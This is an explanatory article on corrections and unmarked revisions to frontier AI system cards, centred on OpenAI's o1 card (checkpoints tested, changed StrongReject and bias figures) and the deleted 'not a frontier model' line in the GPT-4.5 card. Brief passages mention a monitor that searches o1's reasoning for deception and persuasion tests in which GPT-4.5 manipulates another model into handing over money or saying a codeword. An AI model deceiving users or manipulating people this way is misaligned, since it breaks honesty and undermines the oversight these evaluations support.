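# Corrections and later revisions to the system cards of frontier AI models

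## What a system card is and the ways it can change after release

A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a model, what risks it found and why it judged the model safe to release. Some developers call it a model card. The developer runs most of the tests itself and usually publishes the card on the day of release. Many cards change after that, as developers fix errors, add facts they had left out, revise scores downward and rewrite their descriptions of safeguards, which are the measures in or around a model that limit harmful use. Developers sometimes make these changes without notice.

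### What a card contains and who uses it

Cards were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each machine-learning model, giving its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. They also asked for the model's date, its version and how it differed from previous versions, so that readers could match known bugs to the right version. Developers were to update the card with each new model release, but the proposed list of details has no entry for the date or version of the card itself.

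Cards for the most capable models are now book-length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model carries out tasks on a computer, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intended), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' website *Model Cards*.

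The few sentences in which the developer draws a conclusion about risk matter far more than the rest of the document. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Developers base such conclusions on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

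Mitchell and colleagues had a wide readership in mind, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) observe in *Silent Updates* that regulators, researchers and companies building on a model increasingly use published evaluations as evidence of how it behaves. Other readers learn about a card secondhand. Anthropic (2026), for instance, summarizes its cards for a general audience on its Transparency Hub, giving release dates and the main conclusions about risk. Changing a card does not automatically update such summaries or copies of the card.

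Few of these readers can check a card's claims. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. Outside testers add some independent evidence, and OpenAI includes summaries of their findings in its cards. But OpenAI also reviews and approves the testers' own publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Only the developer knows enough to correct most of what is in a card.

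### Checkpoints, and why testing starts before the model is finished

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions and refuses requests. The developer saves the state of the model at various points during training. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, or snapshot, and the one that users receive is the release checkpoint. Developers also make side versions for testing. For example, a "helpful-only" version answers any request, even a harmful one, so testers can measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

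Ideally, every result in a card would come from the release checkpoint or a version with the same underlying abilities. Anthropic comes close to this in the Fable 5.1 card, where it says that evaluations used the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise. But it also gives outside evaluators different versions of the model, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reported that red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had worked with GPT-4o snapshots from different stages of training for several months before deployment.

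A system card may report tests of an earlier checkpoint than the released model, mostly because of timing. A developer needs the results before it decides whether to release, and the most demanding tests are slow, since they can involve custom datasets, extra training to draw out hidden abilities, and outside experts. Post-training continues during testing, partly to fix faults that the tests reveal. The developer would have to freeze the model for as long as the slowest test takes in order to test only the last checkpoint. It can instead test a nearly finished model and argue that the remaining changes make no difference to the result, as OpenAI (2024) did in its card for o1.

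People who know the process disagree about whether it is acceptable to test an earlier checkpoint instead of the released model. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report of April 2025, wrote that a former technical employee considered this bad practice, and that OpenAI replied that the checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Much depends on what changes in the last weeks of post-training. Training a model to format its answers better is unlikely to increase its knowledge of virology. Training it to follow instructions better is a more serious concern, because it might raise the model's score on a long task that it previously abandoned halfway. Without tests of both checkpoints, outsiders have little evidence of how much the results would differ.

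Developers could at least disclose differences between the versions they tested and the one they released. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, a developer should state which of the tested versions were identical to the released model, or make clear that none was. If an evaluation did not include the released version, the developer should estimate the difference in capability, in words or numbers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, has a similar entry for results from versions other than the released one. Without this information, a system card can mislead readers about the released model even if every sentence in it is accurate.

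### Why developers revise cards

A correction, in the strict sense, replaces a statement that was already wrong when the developer published the card. For example, someone may have copied a number into the wrong row or run a test with the wrong settings.

Sometimes the card left something out. Omissions are harder to judge than errors because no card is complete or expected to be. Failing to credit an outside contributor has no bearing on the model's safety, but if the card doesn't state which checkpoint the testers used, that might change how much weight a careful reader gives a whole chapter of results.

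Sometimes a card was accurate when published, but the model or its safeguards changed afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes by where they happen. The developer can change the model itself, through further post-training or by compressing it to cut running costs. It can also change the system around the model, such as the model's standing instructions, the classifiers that block requests, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. There can also be differences between the ways people access the model, such as a chatbot and the programming interface for software developers. The model's public name may stay the same through all of this.

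One card can need revision for all of these reasons within weeks. For example, the June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a wrong risk level, a missing credit and a safeguard that Anthropic had since changed.

An outsider may be unable to tell an error in a system card from a later change to the system. If a researcher repeats a test a month after release and gets a worse score than the one in the card, the developer may have made a mistake, or it may have changed the system since. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents, so the researcher has to take the developer's word for which explanation is right.

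Two published scores for a model can also differ without either being a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may not match the figures OpenAI gave at launch.

### The forms a revision takes

Whether a change to the model calls for a change to the card depends on what one thinks a card is. If it is a record of tests on a certain date, later events cannot make it false, and the developer should leave it alone and publish something new. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks (their standing policies on catastrophic risk), excludes system cards largely because they report on a point in time. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* makes the same distinction between system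 cards, which cover safety measures only at launch, and the web page that OpenAI set up for continuing updates. But people also read a card as a description of the product they are using, and an out-of-date passage about safeguards misleads them even if the card is dated. Developers have not settled on one view, which partly explains why revisions take so many forms.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the forms. A company called Larkfield releases a model called Heron on March 3 and reports in the system card that Heron refused 97% of harmful requests.

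In a **correction with a changelog**, the developer replaces the wrong text and records the change in a dated list, inside the document or beside it. Larkfield discovers that its script counted some refusals twice, so it corrects the figure and adds a line at the front: "March 14: corrected the refusal rate in Section 4 from 97% to 91%."

A **dated note** is a single dated notice that the developer puts in the card without keeping a running list of changes. It may explain the change fully or contain only the word "updated" and a date. Larkfield adds a sentence under the heading of its hacking tests: "Note, March 20: we ran these tests on a checkpoint from February."

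An **addendum** is a separate document that adds to the card without changing its text. In May, Larkfield releases Heron 1.1 with six pages of new results and refers readers to the March card for its methods. Anthropic similarly published an addendum to its May 2025 Claude 4 card for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and dated updates together with full cards.

**Reissued card.** The developer publishes the whole document again under a new date or version number. Larkfield repeats all its tests in June and puts out "Heron System Card, version 2". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) contains a proposal for doing this methodically, with a version history inside the card that gives each version's number and date, whether the change was major or minor, and, for a safety fix, which parts of the card it affected. (The specimen history jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2, which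 leaves the reader wondering what became of 1.1.)

In an **unmarked edit**, the developer changes the published file without noting the change in it. For example, Larkfield deletes a sentence saying that outside experts tested Heron's hacking ability, but leaves the cover date as March 3. Only someone with a copy of the old file could tell. Zhu found nine similar cases among safety frameworks, in which a developer changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

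A changelog can be incomplete. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed, which ranged from a full marked-up copy to a blog post to nothing. Where a developer gave an account short of a marked-up copy, 64% of the material changes were missing or only partly described, and 30% were missing entirely. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu. They also concern policies rather than test reports, so the rate may differ for system cards, but readers still cannot assume that a system card's changelog lists every change.

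### Four questions to ask of any revision

The form of a revision is a poor guide to how serious it is. Larkfield could record a spelling correction in a careful changelog entry and edit the account of a failed safety test without marking the change. To compare real cases, a reader needs to know what changed, whether the change affected a safety conclusion, how the developer marked it, and whether the old text is still available.

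*What changed?* A useful answer gives the old wording or number as well as the new one. "Updated Section 4" does not qualify.

*Did the change affect a safety conclusion?* Some safety conclusions determine whether a developer can release a model. When OpenAI released o1, its rules allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. A revision that moves a rating across such a line plainly matters. Revisions that change the evidence but not the conclusion are harder to judge. Heron's drop from 97% to 91% might be trivial, or it might take the model below a 95% minimum that Larkfield had set for itself. If the conclusion stays the same, readers will want to know whether anyone at the company rechecked it against the new number.

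When a developer marks a change to a system card, the position of the notice matters as well as its wording. In a 200-page document, a line at the front will be seen by readers who would never come across a footnote on page 140.

Whether a developer marks its changes is separate from whether the old text is still available. Zhu describes a compliance document in which Anthropic lists the changes across four versions, but the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosted them, so readers can't verify the list. In other cases, a developer edits a page without notice, but the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, has captured the earlier text. Anyone who thinks to compare the two copies can see what changed, though not why.

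## The OpenAI o1 card and the section added two weeks later

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a 49-page system card. The model is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. It replaced o1-preview, released in September. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a section to the card listing the checkpoint it had used for each group of tests. OpenAI had run all of the dangerous-capability evaluations on a checkpoint older than the one users received.

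The original PDF and the revised web page are both still available, so anyone can compare them. One reader also published a long review of the original before OpenAI had explained anything, and it is a good record of how the card confused people.

### What the original card disclosed

OpenAI did mention in the original card that it had tested more than one version of o1, but readers had to piece this together from scattered statements. On page 2, OpenAI warned that numbers for the model in production "may vary slightly" depending on system updates, final parameters and other factors. Most readers would take that for boilerplate. On page 13, it wrote that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". On page 15, it described the model in its dangerous-capability tests as "near-final" and "post-mitigation",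 meaning after safety training. In a note on page 28, it explained that the o1-preview results came from that model's final checkpoint.

The statements on pages 15 and 28 together mean that OpenAI was comparing an unfinished o1 with a finished o1-preview, though it never said so in one sentence. The practice was not new, since OpenAI also acknowledged on page 28 that it had previously evaluated a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview.

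OpenAI also did not explain how the near-final o1 differed from the released one, or say which version it tested for refusals, hallucinations, bias and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But on page 14, OpenAI wrote that its dangerous-capability testing had included "a final sweep before model launch", which sounds like a test of the final model.

Few people would have cared about any of this if o1 had scored well. But o1 did worse than o1-preview on several of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is dangerous:

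- In a set of hacking puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 46% of those at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level. o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%.
- In MLE-bench, a model enters past machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, 13 points more than o1.
- In BioLP-Bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36% and o1 scored 33–34%.
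- In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real faults in published software. The two were almost level, with 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1.

OpenAI attributed most of the gap in hacking scores to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It is strange for a company to report that its new flagship follows instructions worse than the preview it replaces, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

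### How readers found out

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, complained on the day of the release that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not used the release version, and was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this better.

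In another thread, Roon said more specifically that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every way that mattered. Another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. The answer was that progress was so fast that OpenAI now had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant more to certify that a model was not dangerous than to show off what it could do.

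Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, reproduced these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He had drafted a review of the whole card before learning that much of it described a different checkpoint, and had to rewrite the review. On the morning of December 11, he sent OpenAI the draft and asked which parts of the card described the released o1 and which described o1 pro, a more expensive mode that uses more computation per answer. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13.

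For two weeks, the best public explanation of which model OpenAI had tested was a handful of social media posts by an employee writing under the pseudonym Roon. The posts were accurate but incomplete, because Roon did not say which of the other results came from the released model. Someone who downloaded the card also had no way of knowing that the posts existed.

### What OpenAI added

By the time OpenAI revised the card, it had changed the model. On December 17, OpenAI (2024) announced in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* that it was giving developers a version with further post-training, o1-2024-12-17, and would soon move ChatGPT to it. The company wrote that the new version kept the frontier capabilities evaluated in the system card.

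On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the card, "Scope of testing", that named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations (refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias) on the December 5 release, along with the tests of chain-of-thought safety and multilingual performance. It used the near-final checkpoint for the dangerous-capability evaluations and external red teaming.

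OpenAI also said the later version was better at following instructions and keeping to a requested format. It called these changes "incremental post-training improvements" and said the base model, the product of pretraining, was the same. OpenAI had "determined" that the earlier results still applied. It did not explain how it had reached that conclusion, and it published no test that it had run on both checkpoints.

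A footnote excludes the December 17 version from the card. Once ChatGPT switched to that version, o1-2024-12-17, its users had a model that the card no longer described and that was at least two rounds of post-training away from the one in the dangerous-capability tests. Their assurance was the sentence in the developer announcement about keeping the same frontier capabilities. A developer choosing a model will read that sentence as a promise that the new version is no weaker. It is not clear that OpenAI also meant the new version is no stronger, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know.

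The added section cleared up most of the confusion, but some of it is inconsistent with the rest of the card. OpenAI wrote there that it had tested chain-of-thought safety on the December 5 release, but in the chapter on that subject it describes running its deception monitor, a model that searches o1's reasoning for signs of deceiving the user, on answers from o1-preview. Its figure for o1, 0.17% of answers flagged, comes from that run. OpenAI also wrote in the new section that all external red teaming used the near-final checkpoint, but in the red-teaming chapter it describes testers using "various snapshots" from October to early December. "Near-final" may therefore refer loosely to several versions.

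### How OpenAI marked the change, and what else it changed

A footnote to the new section gives the date OpenAI added it, but the web page puts footnotes at the end, after the references. The top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024", so a reader who checks the date there will conclude that nothing has changed since the launch. The first item in the reference list, a paper on a training method called deliberative alignment, has an access date of December 21, so OpenAI also edited the card after December 19.

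The new section concerns the dangerous-capability tests, but every result in the text and tables of that chapter is the same in both versions. Some numbers elsewhere did change, and OpenAI did not mark any of those changes.

| | PDF of December 5 | Later web page |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints named | None | Two |
| Hacking puzzles solved by o1 (high school, college, professional) | 46%, 13%, 13% | Same |
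| SWE-bench Verified, o1 | 40.9% | Same |
| Virology troubleshooting, o1 | 59% | Same |
| Risk ratings | Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; low for hacking and autonomy | Same |
| StrongReject jailbreak test, o1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| StrongReject jailbreak test, o1-preview | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Safe answers to requests for self-harm instructions, o1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
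| Explicit bias test, weight given to age, o1-preview | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Bias tests, scores for o1 | Given | Missing |

The StrongReject change matters most because it affects whether OpenAI's safety training appears to have gone backwards. StrongReject is an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI's score measures how safe a model remains against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. In the PDF, o1 (0.72) is clearly less resistant than o1-preview (0.84). On the web page, o1-preview scores 0.66, which makes o1 the more resistant model.

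OpenAI gave no reason for the new figure, and the card doesn't show which one is right. OpenAI's reported scores on this test have varied elsewhere too. In the card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in January, OpenAI (2025) gave o1-mini a StrongReject score of 0.72, while both versions of the o1 card list 0.83. The 0.66 may not even be the newer number. In the examples from the evaluation group Apollo Research, the web page calls the model "o1-redteam" where the PDF has "o1", which looks like an internal name left over from a draft. If parts of the web page come from an earlier draft, the score could too.

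The bias figure is easier to resolve. The test measures how much weight a model gives to a person's age, gender and race when it makes decisions, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. Both versions give o1-preview an average of 0.20 across the three. The gender score is 0.29 and the race score is 0.24, so the age score must be 0.07, since 0.70 would raise the average to 0.41. OpenAI also repeated 0.07 in the o3-mini card. Someone almost certainly misplaced a digit while preparing the web page, introducing an error in a revision meant to make the card clearer.

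The web page for the o1 card lacks the bias scores that support one of its claims. OpenAI still states there that o1 did worse than GPT-4o, its main model at the time, when the test mentioned a person's characteristics explicitly, and better when the test only implied them. It refers readers to the appendix for details, but only the PDF's appendix gives the scores: 0.29 for o1 against 0.20 for GPT-4o in the explicit test, and 0.21 against 0.46 in the implicit one.

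OpenAI also rewrote its account of safeguards. The PDF called them a "preliminary mitigation stack" and mentioned that OpenAI suspended users who misused the model. It also referred to unspecified "test-time strategies" against the spread of weapons knowledge, meaning measures that operate while the model is answering. None of these phrases appears on the web page, which instead emphasizes deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason explicitly about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI may well have kept all the old measures, since the new text still refers in general terms to acting on violations, but a reader can't tell whether the company changed its safeguards or only its description of them.

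### How a careful reader went wrong

Mowshowitz reviewed the original card section by section and noted what he thought each result applied to. OpenAI published the new section six days after his review, and comparing the two shows what readers of the original card were missing.

OpenAI had run the refusal, StrongReject and hallucination tests on the December 5 release. But once he knew that some tests had used an earlier checkpoint, he assumed that nearly all of them had. He wrote that the refusal tests showed no improvement over o1-preview because OpenAI had not tested the real o1. He called the fall in the StrongReject score substantial backsliding and hoped that the released model had reversed it. He guessed that hallucinations had also improved late in development. If the original StrongReject figures were right, the model that people were using had backslid.

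Mowshowitz made the opposite mistake about METR. Because its results were strong, he inferred that it had tested the final o1. METR had in fact worked with an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro. OpenAI is only partly to blame, because it disclosed this on page 13 of the PDF, in the opening sentence of the passage on METR's work. But Mowshowitz missed it even though he read that passage closely enough to quote long extracts, which shows how little a single phrase does to inform readers when the rest of the document is vague.

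Anyone who discounted the refusal and jailbreak results was ignoring evidence about the actual product. Anyone who treated METR's result as a measurement of the final model was, if anything, underestimating that model, because the released version followed instructions better than the one METR had. Mowshowitz already considered METR's finding the most worrying part of the card.

He was right about the dangerous-capability tests, and had become suspicious before he knew the reason. In his first draft, he refused to believe the autonomy results because o1 seemed much better than o1-preview in practice, yet the charts showed almost no progress. But this kind of check requires having used the model, and it works only when the discrepancy is large.

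The American and British AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release, using a version that was different, or at least not clearly identified. OpenAI wrote only that they had tested "a version of the o1 model". *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which the institutes published on December 18, describes that version in more detail. It had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adjust their prompts and add ways for it to recover from errors. They wrote that a version better optimized for using tools might do better on many tests, and that they were making no claims about other versions. They did not name the checkpoint, but the faults they describe are similar to those that OpenAI said it had reduced after the near-final checkpoint.

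OpenAI never answered the other half of the question that Mowshowitz had put to it. Neither version of the card mentions o1 pro.

### Whether the earlier checkpoint was good enough

OpenAI's defence is that the two checkpoints shared a base model and differed by small improvements, including better format and instruction following. This is fairly convincing for tests of knowledge, which depend mostly on what a model learned in earlier training.

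Roon's point about certification strengthens the defence. When a test is meant to show that a model is below a danger level, an error of a few points makes no difference if the score is far below that level. OpenAI also used a "pre-mitigation" model, without the final safety training, for many of the tests, and tried custom training and special prompts to bring out hidden abilities. The release checkpoint is not necessarily the best one for finding the limits of what a model can do.

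Mowshowitz objected that this gets the logic of safety testing backwards. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do, but concluding that a model is safe requires an upper bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint reduces the lower bound and makes the model look safer than it is.

The objection is strongest for tests in which the model has to take dozens of steps with software tools, because a model that understands the problem can still fail by giving a command in the wrong format. Three sets of testers reported problems like this with o1. OpenAI blamed instruction following for most of the gap in hacking scores. The two government institutes had to work around faulty tool calls. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

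METR's results also show how much of a model's ability such faults can hide. With a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools and feeds it the results), o1 appeared to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, o1 matched people who had two hours for each task. METR did not consider even this a good upper limit on o1's abilities.

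OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements that included better instruction and format following. Weaknesses in these areas had held down many of the scores, so even a small change in training could improve the results substantially if it fixed them.

OpenAI has never published the two o1 checkpoints side by side, but some of its later numbers help show how much they differed. The near-final checkpoint scored 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI reported 48.9% for the new version in its December 17 announcement. The announcement listed o1-preview at 41.3%, the same as in the system card, which suggests that OpenAI had not changed the test.

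OpenAI reported a similar figure for o1, 48%, in the o3-mini card. It used the same publicly available scaffold as in the o1 card, Agentless, but only 477 of the 500 tasks. The smaller set can't account for the increase, because the near-final checkpoint would have scored only about 43% on it even if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks. Some of the remaining gain may have come after December 5, since OpenAI did not specify which version of o1 it used for this comparison. But post-training with the same base model seems to have raised a dangerous-capability score by at least five points between the near-final checkpoint and the versions of the following weeks.

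Scores can also fall between versions. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions, the December 5 release answered 47% correctly and the December 17 version 42.6%, while o1-preview stayed at 42%. OpenAI released all of these versions, and a drop of more than four points on that many questions is unlikely to be due to chance. Results from one checkpoint are only a rough guide to the next, even when a developer calls the changes minor.

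The remaining question is whether a few points could have changed a risk rating. o1 was already at medium for persuasion and weapons, and medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model. Its other two ratings, for hacking and autonomy, were low.

The low rating for hacking was probably right. In January, OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 61% of the high-school puzzles and 21% at each of the two harder levels, and still rated it low. (It had updated a few of the puzzles in between.) The released o1 would have needed to do much better than the near-final checkpoint to exceed those scores.

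The rating for autonomy is less clear. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, and cited its performance on SWE-bench Verified. o3-mini scored 61% with an internal set of tools for editing and debugging files. With Agentless, it scored 39%, nine points less than o1 in the same comparison. OpenAI did not report a score for o1 with the internal tools. The original o1 card stated that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files, but the December 17 version could connect to outside software. A test of that version with better tools might have led to a medium rating. Before any of this, Mowshowitz had written that he would not be surprised if o1 belonged at medium in more categories, but would be surprised if it belonged at high.

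Raising either of the low ratings to medium would not have stopped the release, so the case against OpenAI's decision on o1 is weak, but the case against its method is stronger. o1 was far enough below the "high" line that OpenAI could be imprecise without changing the decision, but OpenAI did not show readers how far below it was, or measure how much the last weeks of training had added. A developer that used the same approach with a model just below the line could unknowingly release something that its own rules prohibit. Tools made a 22-point difference to o3-mini's results, which suggests that a developer can also miss more by testing with poor tools than by testing a slightly old checkpoint. The o1 tests had both problems, because the old checkpoint was bad at using tools.

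OpenAI could have fixed this with fairly little effort. Many of the dangerous-capability tests run automatically, so it could have repeated those on the release checkpoint and kept the older results for tests that need weeks of work by human experts.

### How later cards identify the tested model

OpenAI did almost exactly that with its next reasoning model, o3-mini, whose card it published on January 31, 2025, with a "Scope of testing" section from the start. The section again named a near-final checkpoint and a launched one. This time OpenAI had used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and for two persuasion studies with human participants. It wrote that everything else came from the final model. It also repeated the checkpoint's name in the passages on the persuasion studies, so readers who went straight to those results would still see it.

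OpenAI also changed the wording of its assurance slightly. For o1, it had written that the earlier test results were "applicable" to the later version, but for o3-mini it wrote that the risk recommendations based on those results "remain valid". The later claim is narrower and easier to defend, because a score can change by several points without changing the recommendation.

Even so, the list in the o3-mini card's scope section left out one exception. In the passage on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI noted that the 61% score with internal tools came from a "non-final checkpoint" that differed slightly from the launch candidate. Anyone who relied on the scope section would attribute the score to the released model. This was the most consequential coding result in the card, because OpenAI cited o3-mini's performance on that test as the reason for raising its autonomy rating to medium.

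OpenAI later also addressed the gap over "pro" modes. In the GPT-5 card, it explained that it had not repeated its safety evaluations for the pro setting, which runs the same model with more computation, because it considered the existing results strong proxies.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. This is simpler for readers, who don't have to match each test to a list of checkpoints. If a passage names no version, they can assume that Anthropic tested the final one, whereas in the original o1 card such a passage could refer to either checkpoint. Under this default, if Anthropic forgets to mention an exception, the card is wrong, and the company has a specific error to correct.

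## Unmarked edits and what happens to old versions

OpenAI used a footnote to date the section it added to the o1 card, but it did not note a smaller change it made to the GPT-4.5 card on February 27, 2025, the day it released the model. In the first version of the card, OpenAI stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" (a frontier model is one at the leading edge of AI capability). Within hours, it replaced the file with one that lacked the statement.

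### The GPT-4.5 deletion

According to *GPT-4.5*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, the public saw the GPT-4.5 system card first, before the livestream and the launch post. The card's line about frontier models made readers expect a strange release, the article reports.

At the bottom of page 7, at the start of the chapter on dangerous-capability evaluations, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model but was the company's largest language model, and improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. The model knew more about the world than its predecessors, wrote better and had a more refined personality. But it introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research (OpenAI's agent for online research) on most of the tests in the chapter.

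That same afternoon, TechCrunch put a note at the top of its launch story, timed at 2:40 pm Pacific, reporting that OpenAI had removed the line and linking to the old file. Kowatek's repost, *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet*, shows the original article below the note. TechCrunch revised its article more openly than OpenAI had revised the card, although it slightly misquoted the missing line as "not a frontier AI model".

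That evening, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but 'Orion's' capabilities already lag competitors* that OpenAI had, "for reasons unclear", deleted the line. The landing page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, has no notice or explanation of the change. None of the press reports or commentaries mentions a notice in the new file.

These accounts also leave the extent of the edit uncertain. All of them describe the loss of a single line or sentence, but none quotes what replaced it. OpenAI may have cut only the opening words and kept the rest of the sentence, which was about the model's size and efficiency. None compares the rest of the two files, so OpenAI may have made other changes too.

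The deletion is hard to call a correction, because the deleted line was not clearly wrong. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), described the model as "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", which is learning patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data. This description need not contradict the deleted line, because a model can be the most advanced of its kind and still be weaker overall than models that reason before they answer.

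The results in the first version of the card mostly support the view that GPT-4.5 was weaker overall. It scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and 40% on a set of long computer tasks. Those scores were 30 and 38 points below deep research, respectively. The exception was persuasion, where GPT-4.5 convinced another model to hand over money in 57% of conversations in one simulated game, more often than any other model OpenAI tested. In another game, which involved tricking a model into using a secret codeword, GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research. OpenAI called the persuasion results state of the art, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had no new frontier capabilities.

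### Why the word "frontier" could matter

Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On GPT-4.5*, accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the model posed no new risks. His one complaint about the card was the deleted claim that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, which the philosopher Toby Ord had highlighted. OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models, so if it could declare that its largest model was not one, it could exempt that model from them.

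The idea that OpenAI had this in mind is only an inference, and the company's handling of GPT-4.5 does little to support it. OpenAI published a full card and rated the model under its usual safety rules. It ran automated dangerous-capability tests during training and again on the launched model, and Apollo Research and METR also did some testing. OpenAI did omit one step, a new round of attacks by human red teamers, and used tests derived from earlier rounds instead. But the reason it gave was different: models were still far from perfect scores on those tests.

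Deleting the line would also have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that its commitments did not cover GPT-4.5, which suggests that the company was not looking for an exemption. OpenAI may have decided that "not a frontier model" was a poor way to introduce an expensive new product, or that the phrase was too easy to misread. It has given no explanation that settles why the line was removed.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI did use the term to justify publishing less. It launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so there would be no separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This shows that Mowshowitz was right to worry about the label, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI edited the GPT-4.5 card in February.

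Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the deletion, because it did not retract the claim. He wanted OpenAI to affirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and to automatically treat any future model trained with more computation than its predecessors as a frontier model too.

The disagreement is partly about whether "frontier" refers to a model's size or its abilities. GPT-4.5 clearly qualified by size, and Interconnects called it a frontier model mainly because it was the biggest the public had ever been able to try. In the deleted passage, OpenAI seems to have meant abilities. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it works badly as a trigger for safety testing because a developer has to test a model to learn its abilities, whereas it knows the amount of computation used in training beforehand.

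Mowshowitz's rule has a weakness too. The much smaller o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. A rule based on training computation alone could therefore exempt a small model that is more dangerous than a large one. A developer could avoid both problems by treating a model as frontier if it meets either test.

### How an outsider can prove an unmarked edit

The GPT-4.5 edit was easy to catch because reporters had already quoted the line. Few people would notice a changed digit in a table, like those on the o1 web page, unless they compared the two versions systematically. A systematic comparison requires a copy of each version, a way to tell whether the copies differ, a way to see what changed in the text, and evidence of when each version was public.

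Readers have to save a copy of a card before anyone knows that it will change. Interconnects kept the first GPT-4.5 file and offered it to readers. Even a copy of the text alone can be useful. One reader's saved version of OpenAI's card on Readwise, an app for storing articles and highlights, still contains the whole deleted passage. A bookmark is not enough, because it opens whatever the developer has since put at that address.

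A file's hash, or fingerprint, is a string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

An employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, uploaded a copy of the GPT-4.5 card soon after the release. Hugging Face's *GPT-4.5-System-Card* page lists it as a 4.09 MB file with a SHA-256 hash that begins 54e6ef8e. Anyone with another copy can check whether the two files are the same by comparing all 64 characters of their hashes. They still have to open the file and look at the bottom of page 7 to tell whether it is the first version or the second.

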